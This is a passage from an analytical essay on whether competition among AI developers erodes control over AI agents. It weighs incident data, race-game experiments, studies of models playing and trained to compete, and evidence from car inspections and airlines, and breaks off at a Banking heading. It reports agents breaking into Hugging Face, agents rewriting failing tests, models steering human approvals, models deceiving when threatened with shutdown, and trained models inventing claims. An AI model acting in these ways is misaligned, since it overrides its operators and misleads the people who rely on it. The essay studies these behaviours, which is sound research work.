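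The delay matters because agents work quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or roughly 290 an hour, according to figures in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At that rate, agents would take more than 700 actions in the two and a half hours that the other run continued. The attack began on July 9, and OpenAI linked it to its models on July 20, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*. OpenAI has since written that safeguards need to operate at the speed of the agents.

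Even if reviewers keep up with alerts on average, a surge could overwhelm them. If an incident set off 5,000 alerts and reviewers kept reading 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. A company could presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but nobody outside the company knows how many.

Corrections are the hardest to measure. Suppose an agent rewrites failing tests in 50 of every 1,000 coding tasks, and its developer retrains it. The rate falls to 5 in 1,000 on the kind of task used in the retraining, a 90% reduction, but only to 30 in 1,000 on unfamiliar tasks, a 40% reduction. An evaluation of the correction therefore has to include tasks that the retraining did not.

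The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether a developer's planned fix addresses the cause of an incident. To do that, outside researchers would need to run the models themselves and, ideally, remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

Human approval alone is a poor measure of control, because a company can record a human decision even when an AI agent has steered it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly told AI agents which option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

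### Measuring competitive pressure

The gap to the nearest rival corresponds to the lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A researcher can measure it by counting the months until a rival releases a model that does equally well on the same tests. But this measure covers only released models, and developers also react to what they think their rivals have in private. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites this as evidence that developers respond to news of each other's progress.

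Another measure is the number of close rivals, such as developers within three months of the leader. Gan predicts faster development when there are more of them, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But a simple count doesn't show how easily customers can switch. A developer with one rival, whose model customers can adopt by changing a line of code, may feel more pressure than a developer with five rivals and customers on three-year contracts. Records of lost contracts would help measure how readily customers switch.

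The time from the end of training to release is easy to calculate when a developer publishes both dates, but it is hard to interpret. A developer might cut it from twelve weeks to six by skipping tests, or by automating them and running twice as many. It also reflects both the pressure on a developer and the developer's response, so using a short release time as evidence that pressure was high and that pressure hurried the release would count the same fact twice. The difference between the planned and actual release dates is a better measure.

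### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is a 55% increase, but the number of recorded incidents per use rose only if use of AI grew by less than 55%. If use doubled, for example, the rate fell by about 22%.

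Changes in reporting could have a similar effect. The database's editors review submissions by hand, and its coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. If the editors heard about 10% of all incidents in 2024 and 15% in 2025, the true totals would be about 2,330 and 2,410, an increase of less than 4%. The editors also keep adding cases from past years, so the published totals for those years change.

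Many of these incidents have nothing to do with operator control. Stanford HAI describes three cases from 2025, one of which is Grok's antisemitic output. In another, swindlers impersonated a Chinese actor with AI-generated video, and in the third, swindlers copied the website of a bankrupt fabric retailer. The swindlers' systems presumably did what their operators wanted.

In the same report's survey of companies, by contrast, the share that reported any AI incident was 8% in both years. Among the companies that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. So incidents may have become more frequent at the companies that have them without affecting a larger share of companies, although companies may also have become better at noticing them.

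A more relevant count comes from a study funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that reports of AI misleading its users or getting around safeguards rose fivefold from late 2025 to early 2026, according to *OpenAI Pauses Advanced AI Model After Repeated Security Evasions*. Use of AI probably did not grow fivefold in a few months, so it is a poor explanation for the rise. But reports can increase quickly once people know what to look for.

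Serious incidents are rare enough that the number in a year could double by chance. Suppose a developer normally averages 4 serious incidents a year and has 8 in the year after a rival catches up. If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate, the probability of exactly k in a year is e⁻⁴4ᵏ/k!. The probabilities for 0 to 7 add up to 94.9%, so 8 or more would occur by chance in about 5% of years.

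This evidence that something changed looks fairly good but is easy to overrate. Among ten such developers, there is a 41% chance that at least one has 8 or more incidents, so the worst record is very weak evidence if a researcher picks it out after seeing all ten. Incidents also cluster, because many copies of an agent share the same faults. If every fault caused two incidents, a developer would have 8 or more by chance 14% of the time.

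A real effect can also be missed when incidents are few. If competition raised the expected number of incidents from 4 to 6 a year, the developer would still have fewer than 8 in about three years out of four.

### Separating competition from capability

Even a reliably measured rise in violations does not show that competition caused it, because models became more capable over the same period. Researchers need a comparison in which competitive pressure changes while capability stays the same.

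A rival's launch may provide evidence of whether competition shortens testing. A developer's next model is about as capable the week after the launch as the week before, so a change in capability is unlikely to explain a sudden cut in testing. For example, a developer might plan eight weeks of testing but release its model after five. In the same month, another developer, whose products do not compete with the rival's new one, cuts its testing from eight weeks to seven, perhaps because testing software has improved. Subtracting that one-week cut from the first developer's three-week cut leaves two weeks to attribute to the launch. Economists call this method difference in differences.

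Its main weakness is that outsiders rarely know what a developer had planned. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving trusted users access to AI for cybersecurity. But that programme had existed since February, and Ding notes that we cannot tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. A developer may also expect a rival's launch and react before it happens.

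Differences in law allow another comparison, for example between two payroll companies that use the same AI agent and face similar rivals, when only one is in a country that requires a person to approve large payments. Because they share an agent, its capability cannot explain a difference in how much human review they keep. If the unregulated company reduces its review whenever a competitor lowers its price, and the regulated one does not, price competition is a likely cause. If the unregulated company reduces its review whatever its competitors do, ordinary cost-cutting is a better explanation.

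The two groups may have differed from the start, which weakens the comparison. Countries often pass such rules after accidents, and cautious companies may choose to operate where the rules are strict. Developers are even harder to compare this way because the large ones sell in most of the same places and face many of the same laws.

Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI has required large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their safety frameworks, the policies for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared three revisions from before that date with five from after it. The share of changes that the developer's own account did not fully identify rose from 60% to 67%, while the share that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%. As Zhu says, eight revisions are too few to show what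 the law caused, and the comparison includes no group of developers that the law did not cover.

A researcher could also compare a developer's public systems with its internal ones, because the company and the technology are the same but customers can react only to failures in the public ones. If the public agents break fewer limits per hour on the same tasks, pressure from customers may be improving control. If the developer loosens the limits on its internal agents whenever a rival catches up, competition for the lead may be weakening control.

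The main weakness here is again that the models differ in capability. Pistillo and colleagues describe the agents inside companies as the real frontier, so the internal models are the least familiar. Developers may also watch their own agents more closely than their customers' agents and so find more violations. Internal systems also face competitive pressure, since they help a developer build its next model. Comparing the same model in public and internal use would remove most of the difference in capability.

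The best comparisons are natural experiments, in which an outside event changes competition for some people but not others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies one. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave certain software companies access to a frontier model, and they began to find flaws in their own code. Independent researchers who looked for flaws in the same code suddenly had a strong competitor, while those who worked on other companies' code did not. The study compares researchers more exposed to this competition with those less exposed, before and after the project began.

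*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* also measures exposure in an earlier period and leaves a gap before the comparison begins. This is because researchers chosen just after finding an unusually large number of flaws in those companies' code would probably have found fewer afterwards whatever Anthropic did. A study of developers chosen because they had just had a bad year would need the same precautions, since their next year would probably look better even if competition stayed equally intense.

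Natural experiments on AI developers are hard to interpret because there are so few developers. If two of five leading developers faced a surprise rival, they would make the two largest cuts in testing by chance one time in ten, even if the rival had no effect. Natural experiments on customers are more promising because thousands of companies use AI agents. After a sudden price cut by one payroll company, for example, researchers might see how its competitors change the permissions they give their agents.

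A developer can test whether a decision made a system less controllable even if it has no rivals. If it dropped a safeguard, for example, it can plant 200 flaws and run the same model with and without the safeguard. If the safeguard catches only 3 flaws that nothing else catches, dropping it reduced control only slightly, whatever the reason for the decision, whereas catching 60 would mean the loss was large.

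### How much weight to give each kind of evidence

An event supports the claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives the claim a 50% probability, and a developer then shortens a planned safety test. If the chance of this was 40% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, and the probability of the claim rises to 67%. A second, independent event of the same kind would raise it to 80%. Someone who started at 20% would reach only 33% after the first event.

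The events have to be independent, though. Five newspaper stories about the same shortened test count as one event, and a reader who counted them as five would wrongly raise their confidence in the claim from 50% to 97%.

The different kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows, with the weakest first.

| Evidence | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Finding out what specialists worry about | Many of the opinions may rest on the same few arguments |
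| Staff testimony | Finding decisions worth investigating | Worried staff may be likelier to speak, and executives can use rivals as an excuse |
| Public policies and incident reports | Dating changes and failures | Companies choose much of what they publish |
| Experiments with simulated rivals | Isolating the effect of competition | The stakes are artificial |
| Internal records | Showing who decided what, when and why | They seldom show what would have happened without rivals |
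| Natural experiments that use internal records | Measuring the effect of competition on real decisions | Suitable events are rare and involve few developers |

This ranking applies to the claim that competition caused a decision. A thorough investigation of a single incident is better than anything in the ranking for establishing that an operator lost control.

A recent expert survey shows why surveys rank so low. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts answered in up to three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the others' responses. They rated "competitive dynamics" among the five most severe risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments took no further precautions, and 7% if they took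 cost-effective ones.

The definition of catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which are much easier to imagine. The experts were not a random sample, since some volunteered and only a fifth of the 826 the researchers invited completed the survey. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as beliefs, not real-world frequencies.

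The larger problem for the present question is that the survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers releasing unsafe systems. The experts were therefore judging how bad such a race would be, with its effect on safety already assumed. The category also included rivalry between states. Experts who had read the same race models might well have given similar answers even if competition had no effect on control. If the survey result was 60% likely if the claim is true and 50% likely if it is false, it should raise a 50% probability for the claim to only about 55%.

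### Findings that should lower confidence

Several possible findings would count against the claim:

- Developers with no close rival have equally weak safeguards on equally capable models. Cost-cutting or technical difficulty would then be enough to explain the weakness.
- Surprise launches by rivals do not change planned testing times, permissions or spending on safety.
- The safeguards that developers drop turn out to have caught almost nothing in tests with planted flaws.
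- Violations per hour fall on a fixed set of tasks while the gap between developers shrinks, and miss rates do not rise.
- Customers leave developers after control failures in large enough numbers to make weak control unprofitable.
- A rule that binds every developer removes the advantage of cutting a safeguard, but they all cut it anyway.

The first kind of evidence would damage the claim most, but it is the hardest to observe because all the leading developers have rivals. Even a developer with a temporary lead may hurry because it expects the others to catch up. Markets for specialised AI may be more useful places to look, since a single company could dominate one for years.

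Most of these findings would weaken only one step in the argument. For instance, if customers punished control failures, the claim might still hold for the systems developers use in-house. A careful developer that stayed profitable would be only weak evidence against the claim, because it is about what competition usually does.

### Why silence from developers proves little

A lack of reported failures should also count against the claim, but how much depends on who decides what to report. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of a serious control failure this year if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false. A year without reports should then lower the probability of the claim from 50% to 17% if the developer publishes every failure, but only to 49% if it publishes one in ten.

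Nobody knows the real fraction. Pistillo and colleagues find that developers' disclosures about how they use and supervise their internal agents are voluntary, sporadic and based on each developer's own measures. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose in general, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford HAI also reports that nearly all leading developers publish results on shared capability tests, but few do so on shared safety tests. Developers also test safety internally, but outsiders can't compare the results.

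Some failures become public only because an outsider gains access. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and gave it extensive unpublished information. However, in the most extensive independent assessment so far, according to Pistillo and colleagues, redactions hid most of the decisive evidence from readers, and the project dropped a planned check of how much computing power went to safety. Evaluators placed inside companies would have the same problem if they could not publish what they found.

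Competition can give developers a reason not to disclose the dangers they find. Ding models a developer that discovers a dangerous capability and can warn the public. The warning helps others defend themselves, but it also reveals something about the developer's progress, which may prompt a rival to speed up. This would hurt a developer with a valuable lead the most, so such a developer warns less often.

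In an example with invented numbers that fit the model, a rival's response harms an advanced developer three times as much as it harms a less advanced one. The advanced developer might then publish 7% of its dangerous findings, and the less advanced one 16%. Doubling the benefit of publishing would double both shares, but in this case it would also double the chance that each warning makes the rival speed up. Someone who counted only the warnings would see that developers had become more open, but not that the race had sped up.

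Developers' accounts of their own policies are incomplete too. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive safety frameworks from seven developers. Where the developer had published an account of the revision, it did not make clear what had changed, and in which direction, for 64% of the material changes. For 30%, the account did not even mention the general kind of commitment. Accounts left out or obscured 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed a numerical example from one threshold.

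Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and would fall to 48% if each counted as a strengthening. Zhu used AI models to check how the changes were classified, and no second person classified them independently. The models' classifications mostly agreed on whether a commitment had become weaker, but agreed less on whether the developer had announced the change properly.

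Mandatory reporting of control failures would make a lack of reports much stronger evidence that no failures had occurred, but it would also complicate comparisons with earlier years. If developers now publish one control failure in ten and a law made them publish eight in ten, the number of reports would rise eightfold even if the number of failures stayed the same.

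## Do people and AI models take more risks when they compete?

Experimenters can set the rules under which people or AI models compete, but they cannot do this for OpenAI or Anthropic. To measure the effect of competition, they have to compare competing participants with non-competing ones. The experiment that most resembles an AI race shows how people behave in a race but lacks that comparison.

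### Safe or Unsafe

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company racing the other's for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in that round, whatever the rival chose. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

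The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 20% chance of ending, so the average length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe carried a risk that took effect only at the end of the race, and only for players who won or tied. They could suffer a setback and lose every point from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

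Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict their choices in the race. Both predictions failed, and from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both risk groups.

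The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups differed in more than risk. In regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant.

A player's expected points in the race, calculated with the paper's formulas, help to explain why the maximum risk mattered so little.

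| Player's choices and rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If players had to choose Safe every round or Unsafe every round, those with a 10% maximum chance of a setback would do better with Unsafe whatever the rival did. With a 60% or 90% maximum, each player would do best by matching the rival, as in a trust game. But players could also mix their choices, which gave every group a reason to play Unsafe occasionally. Against a rival who always chose Safe, choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds was enough to win by half a step. Even with the 90% maximum, this carried only a 10% chance of a setback and earned about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for a tie in which both players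 always chose Safe.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In one of the main regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival chose Safe would have a 70% chance after the rival chose Unsafe. The association was significant in every version of the main regression that included it. The association was smaller in a separate model that gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, and it just missed the usual 5% threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Copying can also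 favour safety, since players were more likely to choose Safe after their rival had done so.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. In the simplest regression that includes race position, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly. In a more detailed regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, being ahead went with fewer Unsafe choices, but this result was significant only if the regression also included the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048 with it, 0.113 without). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with being ahead linked to more Unsafe choices.

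Race position is hard to study in this game because Unsafe choices put a player ahead. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data and found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

Players may also have chosen Unsafe because of the rules rather than out of fear. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe for the higher pay at no risk. A trailing AI developer has no such protection, because its agent can still delete a customer's database.

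Most importantly, the experiment cannot show whether competition makes people take more risks, because every participant had one rival and the same prize to win. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied the risk and kept the competition constant. To find out whether people who choose Unsafe 56% of the time in a race would choose it less often without a rival, they would need another group that could win the same prize by reaching a fixed number of steps alone.

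### Experiments that vary competition

Economists have long studied tournaments, in which pay depends on rank. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review of this work, people often take more risk when it could improve their rank, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize. The results also vary with the rules, the person's gender and whether they won or lost earlier contests.

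Research on patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention, is mostly about speed. Theoretical models suggest that rivalry can speed up innovation or, under some conditions, discourage it. Fernández Domingos and Han found little experimental work on repeated races where risky choices bring faster progress, and cited Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment as an exception.

Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, compared contests of two and eight players and also varied how much performance mattered. In some contests a better performance only improved the odds of winning, while in others the best performance always won. Players were especially prone to take more risk when they had more rivals and performance mattered more. This fits Gan's model of an AI race, in which both factors add to the pressure to hurry.

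Other experiments compare competitors with people who do not compete. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson randomly assigned 115 people to compete or not while playing a card game that measures risk-taking. The competitors were more physiologically aroused but took no more risk on average. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

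Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger project, *Competition and moral behavior*, to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. They had 45 research teams each design an experiment with a competitive group and a control group, then randomly assigned 18,123 people among them. About half the designs measured cheating or deception. Competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. A randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time.

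The effect also varied widely between designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Huber and colleagues estimate, competition would improve behaviour in about three in ten designs. They found no clear effect on average in the half of the designs that other teams rated most highly. A single laboratory game, such as the AI race game, is therefore a poor guide to the effects of competition in general.

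Cheating is also an imperfect measure of carelessness about safety, because a developer can cut its testing from eight weeks to five without deceiving anyone. But a small average effect could matter in a market where the least careful company sets the price, as Birch did for Alder.

### AI models told to compete

Pham and colleagues also had AI models play the race game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The instructions mattered even more. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised a model's share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

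Adding rivals had no consistent effect on risk-taking. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, but adding players also changed the payoffs. It is also unclear whether the models always understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

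*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had four leading models of the time debate one another, with and without a warning that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. When the task was to write persuasive essays, a score for boasting, attacks, alarmist language and flattery rose from 0.27 to 1.18 with the warning, and the factual accuracy of the models' claims fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. On search questions with definite answers, accuracy fell only from 0.24 to 0.20.

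Ma and colleagues then added a neutral judge that commented on the quality of each answer after every round. The score for bad behaviour on the essays fell from 1.18 to 0.71, still well above the score without competition. The drop gives some support to the view that competition does less harm when buyers can judge quality.

The threat of removal may have had more effect than the contest. *Lying to Win* (2026) separates the two in a different game. Without a threat, none of the three models tested deceived. Telling them what counted as losing barely changed this, with deception rates of 0% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Qwen-3-235B and 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the prompt threatened them with shutdown, the rate stayed at 0% for GPT-4o but rose to 42% for Qwen and 27% for Gemini.

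A company that competes faces the threat of elimination, because losing to a rival can bankrupt it. Its AI agent won't know about that threat unless someone tells it, and a payroll company, for example, has little reason to do so. Competition is more likely to affect the agent through the way people train it or let it adapt. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents that repeatedly bid against one another and adjusted their strategies drifted towards deception without instructions to deceive.

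### Training a model to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Their prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source material. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, played the audience of 20 characters, who each read two messages and chose one.

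The researchers used two training methods. In the first, a model wrote two messages, and training made it more likely to write messages like the one most of the audience preferred. The second method also taught the model to predict what the audience would think of the messages. After training, a third AI model checked new messages for problems. The table gives results for the second method.

| Task and model | Wins against its earlier version | Problem | Before training | After training |
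|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Problems became more common in five of these six cases, but most of the increases were small. According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Under the method that produced the 6.3% increase in sales, Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The largest increase in the table was for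 Qwen, which invented figures in nearly three times as many social media posts after training, while Llama did so less often.

The results also depended on the simulated audience. The first audience was a set of characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average, but invented figures in election speeches did not rise on average. Qwen's sales results were the opposite of what one would expect if winning required deception. With the second audience, it won 57.8% of comparisons while its misrepresentation rose by only 6%, well within the variation between runs. With the first, it won just over half while its misrepresentation rose by 40%.

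El and Zou also checked the sales results with people. The 38 participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, so its gain in persuasiveness was not limited to simulated customers. But the participants never received the products. In one example, a trained model invented the claim that a watch case was made of silicone. A real buyer could return the case and leave a bad review, and El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims.

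A more basic problem is that the experiment tests the effect of training for approval, which competition might encourage but does not require. The two messages that competed during training came from the same model, and no rival company was involved. A monopolist could train its sales agent on customers' choices in the same way.

It also lacks a control model trained on messages picked at random, so some of the change could be a side effect of retraining a model on its own writing. This would be easy to check, since each training run took one or two hours on a single chip.

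*Moloch's Bargain* is still useful evidence on whether commercial training can weaken an operator's ability to direct a model. The operator asked for faithful messages, and in most cases the models disobeyed somewhat more often after they were trained to win approval. It is uncertain whether this would happen in a commercial product, because a developer could test for the problem and train against it. OpenAI already blocks some training of this kind. It refused El and Zou's request to train GPT-4o-mini on election material, but allowed training on sales and social media material.

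### From players to companies

In the race game, one person had two minutes to make each decision, with a few pounds at stake. A release at an AI developer involves many people, including lawyers and safety staff who can object. This could make the company more careful than a player, or less careful if everyone assumes that someone else has checked. The game also left out the hazard externality, because a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Players might have chosen Unsafe more often if other people had borne part of the loss.

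None of these experiments includes an operator who must keep a working AI agent under control. To test this, researchers could pay small teams to set up a coding agent for a client, with half the teams competing for the contract and the other half guaranteed to get it. They could then plant the same faults in every agent's work and compare how much freedom each team gave its agent and how many faults the team missed.

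## What do other industries show about competition and safety?

Companies in older industries have competed for decades with lives at stake and far more money than the few pounds that players risk in laboratory experiments. In some of these industries, competition varies enough between places or years for researchers to measure its effect on safety. Single disasters are much weaker evidence about competition, but they are often the best evidence of how a company lost control of an automated system, because official investigators can demand internal records.

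### Car inspections

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution rules. Passing a dirty car pleases the car's owner, but other people breathe the fumes. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete on price, but they could compete by being lenient. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs were worth far more to a garage than the test fee.

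Bennett and colleagues counted the rivals within 0.2 miles of each station and adjusted for each car's model, age and mileage. The pass rate averaged 93% and was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival. About 7,000 of every 100,000 cars would normally fail, and one more rival was associated with about 90 fewer failures.

That is small, but several details point to cheating rather than to cleaner cars:

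- At 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, having neighbours did not raise the pass rate.
- The effect appeared in cars built before 2001, whose test results are easier to manipulate, and almost vanished in newer ones.
- New stations, which had few regular customers, responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones.

A newer study, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026), suggests that the effect was small in New York only because stations there already had so many rivals. It used more than 15 million inspections of older cars in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may operate in each area. About half of the areas had a single firm. When a competitor entered, the existing firm's pass rate on the emissions test rose from 90% to about 95%, so it failed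 about half as many polluting cars as before. Pass rates began to rise two quarters before the competitor opened, presumably because firms wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice.

Most of the harm came when a firm gained its first rival. When Barahona and colleagues applied Bennett and colleagues' method to Santiago, where drivers already had several firms to choose from, they found almost no effect. Measuring competition among AI developers by counting close rivals could therefore be misleading, because a comparison of developers with three rivals and developers with five might find no difference even if the first rival had changed their behaviour a great deal.

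The Chilean study also found that air pollution rose by about 20% in areas where a competitor entered, while the rate of traffic accidents did not measurably change. One explanation is that drivers get their brakes repaired even after an easy pass, for their own safety, but have little reason to care about their exhaust. If so, competition did most damage where the harm fell on outsiders, as one would expect from the hazard externality. However, the rise in pollution may partly reflect an increase in cars, because the government mostly added firms where the number of cars had grown.

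Barahona and colleagues say that enforcement in Chile was already intensive. Instead of stricter enforcement, they recommend letting firms bid for the right to be the only inspector in an area. When Sweden opened its inspection market to private firms in 2010, it barred stations from selling repairs, but pass rates still rose with local competition.

Car inspections are strong evidence that pressure from rivals changes a business's decisions, and in this case those decisions weakened a safeguard. But car owners want the safeguard to fail, whereas a payroll company wants its AI agent to work. A closer parallel would be a market in which AI developers choose and pay the outside evaluators who test their models, because an evaluator that failed too many models might lose customers, as a strict garage does.

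### Airlines

Airline passengers want safety but cannot see how safe an airline is. Savage, a transport economist, calls safety arguably the most important quality of commercial aviation, but notes that airlines rarely compete on it openly. An airline under financial pressure can therefore cut spending on training or maintenance without immediately losing customers.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested whether airlines do this, using data on 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986. An accident can reduce profits, so Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. When the margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, the next year's accident rate was 7.4% lower. At early-1980s accident rates, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

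That basic estimate was not very precise. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The link was strongest at the smaller carriers, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15–20% fewer accidents. The largest carriers showed no clear link, perhaps because they could raise money more easily or because regulators watched them more closely.

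Airline deregulation is a more direct test of competition than low profit is. In 1978, the United States let airlines set their own fares and enter new routes. Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, had more years of data and found that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978. But official accident counts include minor events, such as a passenger's broken ankle in turbulence, and Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, cites a 95% fall in American commercial aviation deaths over two decades.

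Later studies measure competition more directly. Sleiman found that passengers involved in accidents between 1995 and 2018 suffered fewer injuries when the industry was less competitive, and suggested that airlines had put part of their extra profit into safety. In *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, Stamolampros (2022) used monthly data from 1990 to 2014 and found fewer accidents and serious incidents when a few airlines had more of the market, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Airlines merged gradually while technology and training were improving, so neither study can fully separate the effect of competition from the effects of other changes.

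Stamolampros's stronger results have little to do with competition between airlines. Accidents and incidents became more common after rises in interest rates, stock-market volatility and fuel prices, and a monopoly airline would also have to pay more for fuel. A 10% rise in the price of jet fuel was followed three months later by 8–9% more accidents and incidents, though the link was not significant at other delays. Higher fuel prices were also associated with more violations of workplace safety rules, which suggests that managers were cutting corners.

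Even the link between profit and safety may not be a straight line. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, he found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. The likelihood of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% that an airline's performance was above or below the target. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously trades safety for a target, but people take risks to reach a goal that is close. An AI developer a few weeks from a promised release date might do the same, regardless of who set the date.

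Airlines are therefore fairly good evidence that financial pressure changes safety decisions, but weak evidence that rivals are the main source of that pressure. They also suggest that fierce competition doesn't have to make an industry dangerous. Every airline must meet the same government standards, investigators examine every serious crash, and the whole industry learns the cause. AI developers have no equivalent system for the models they use in-house.

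### Banking

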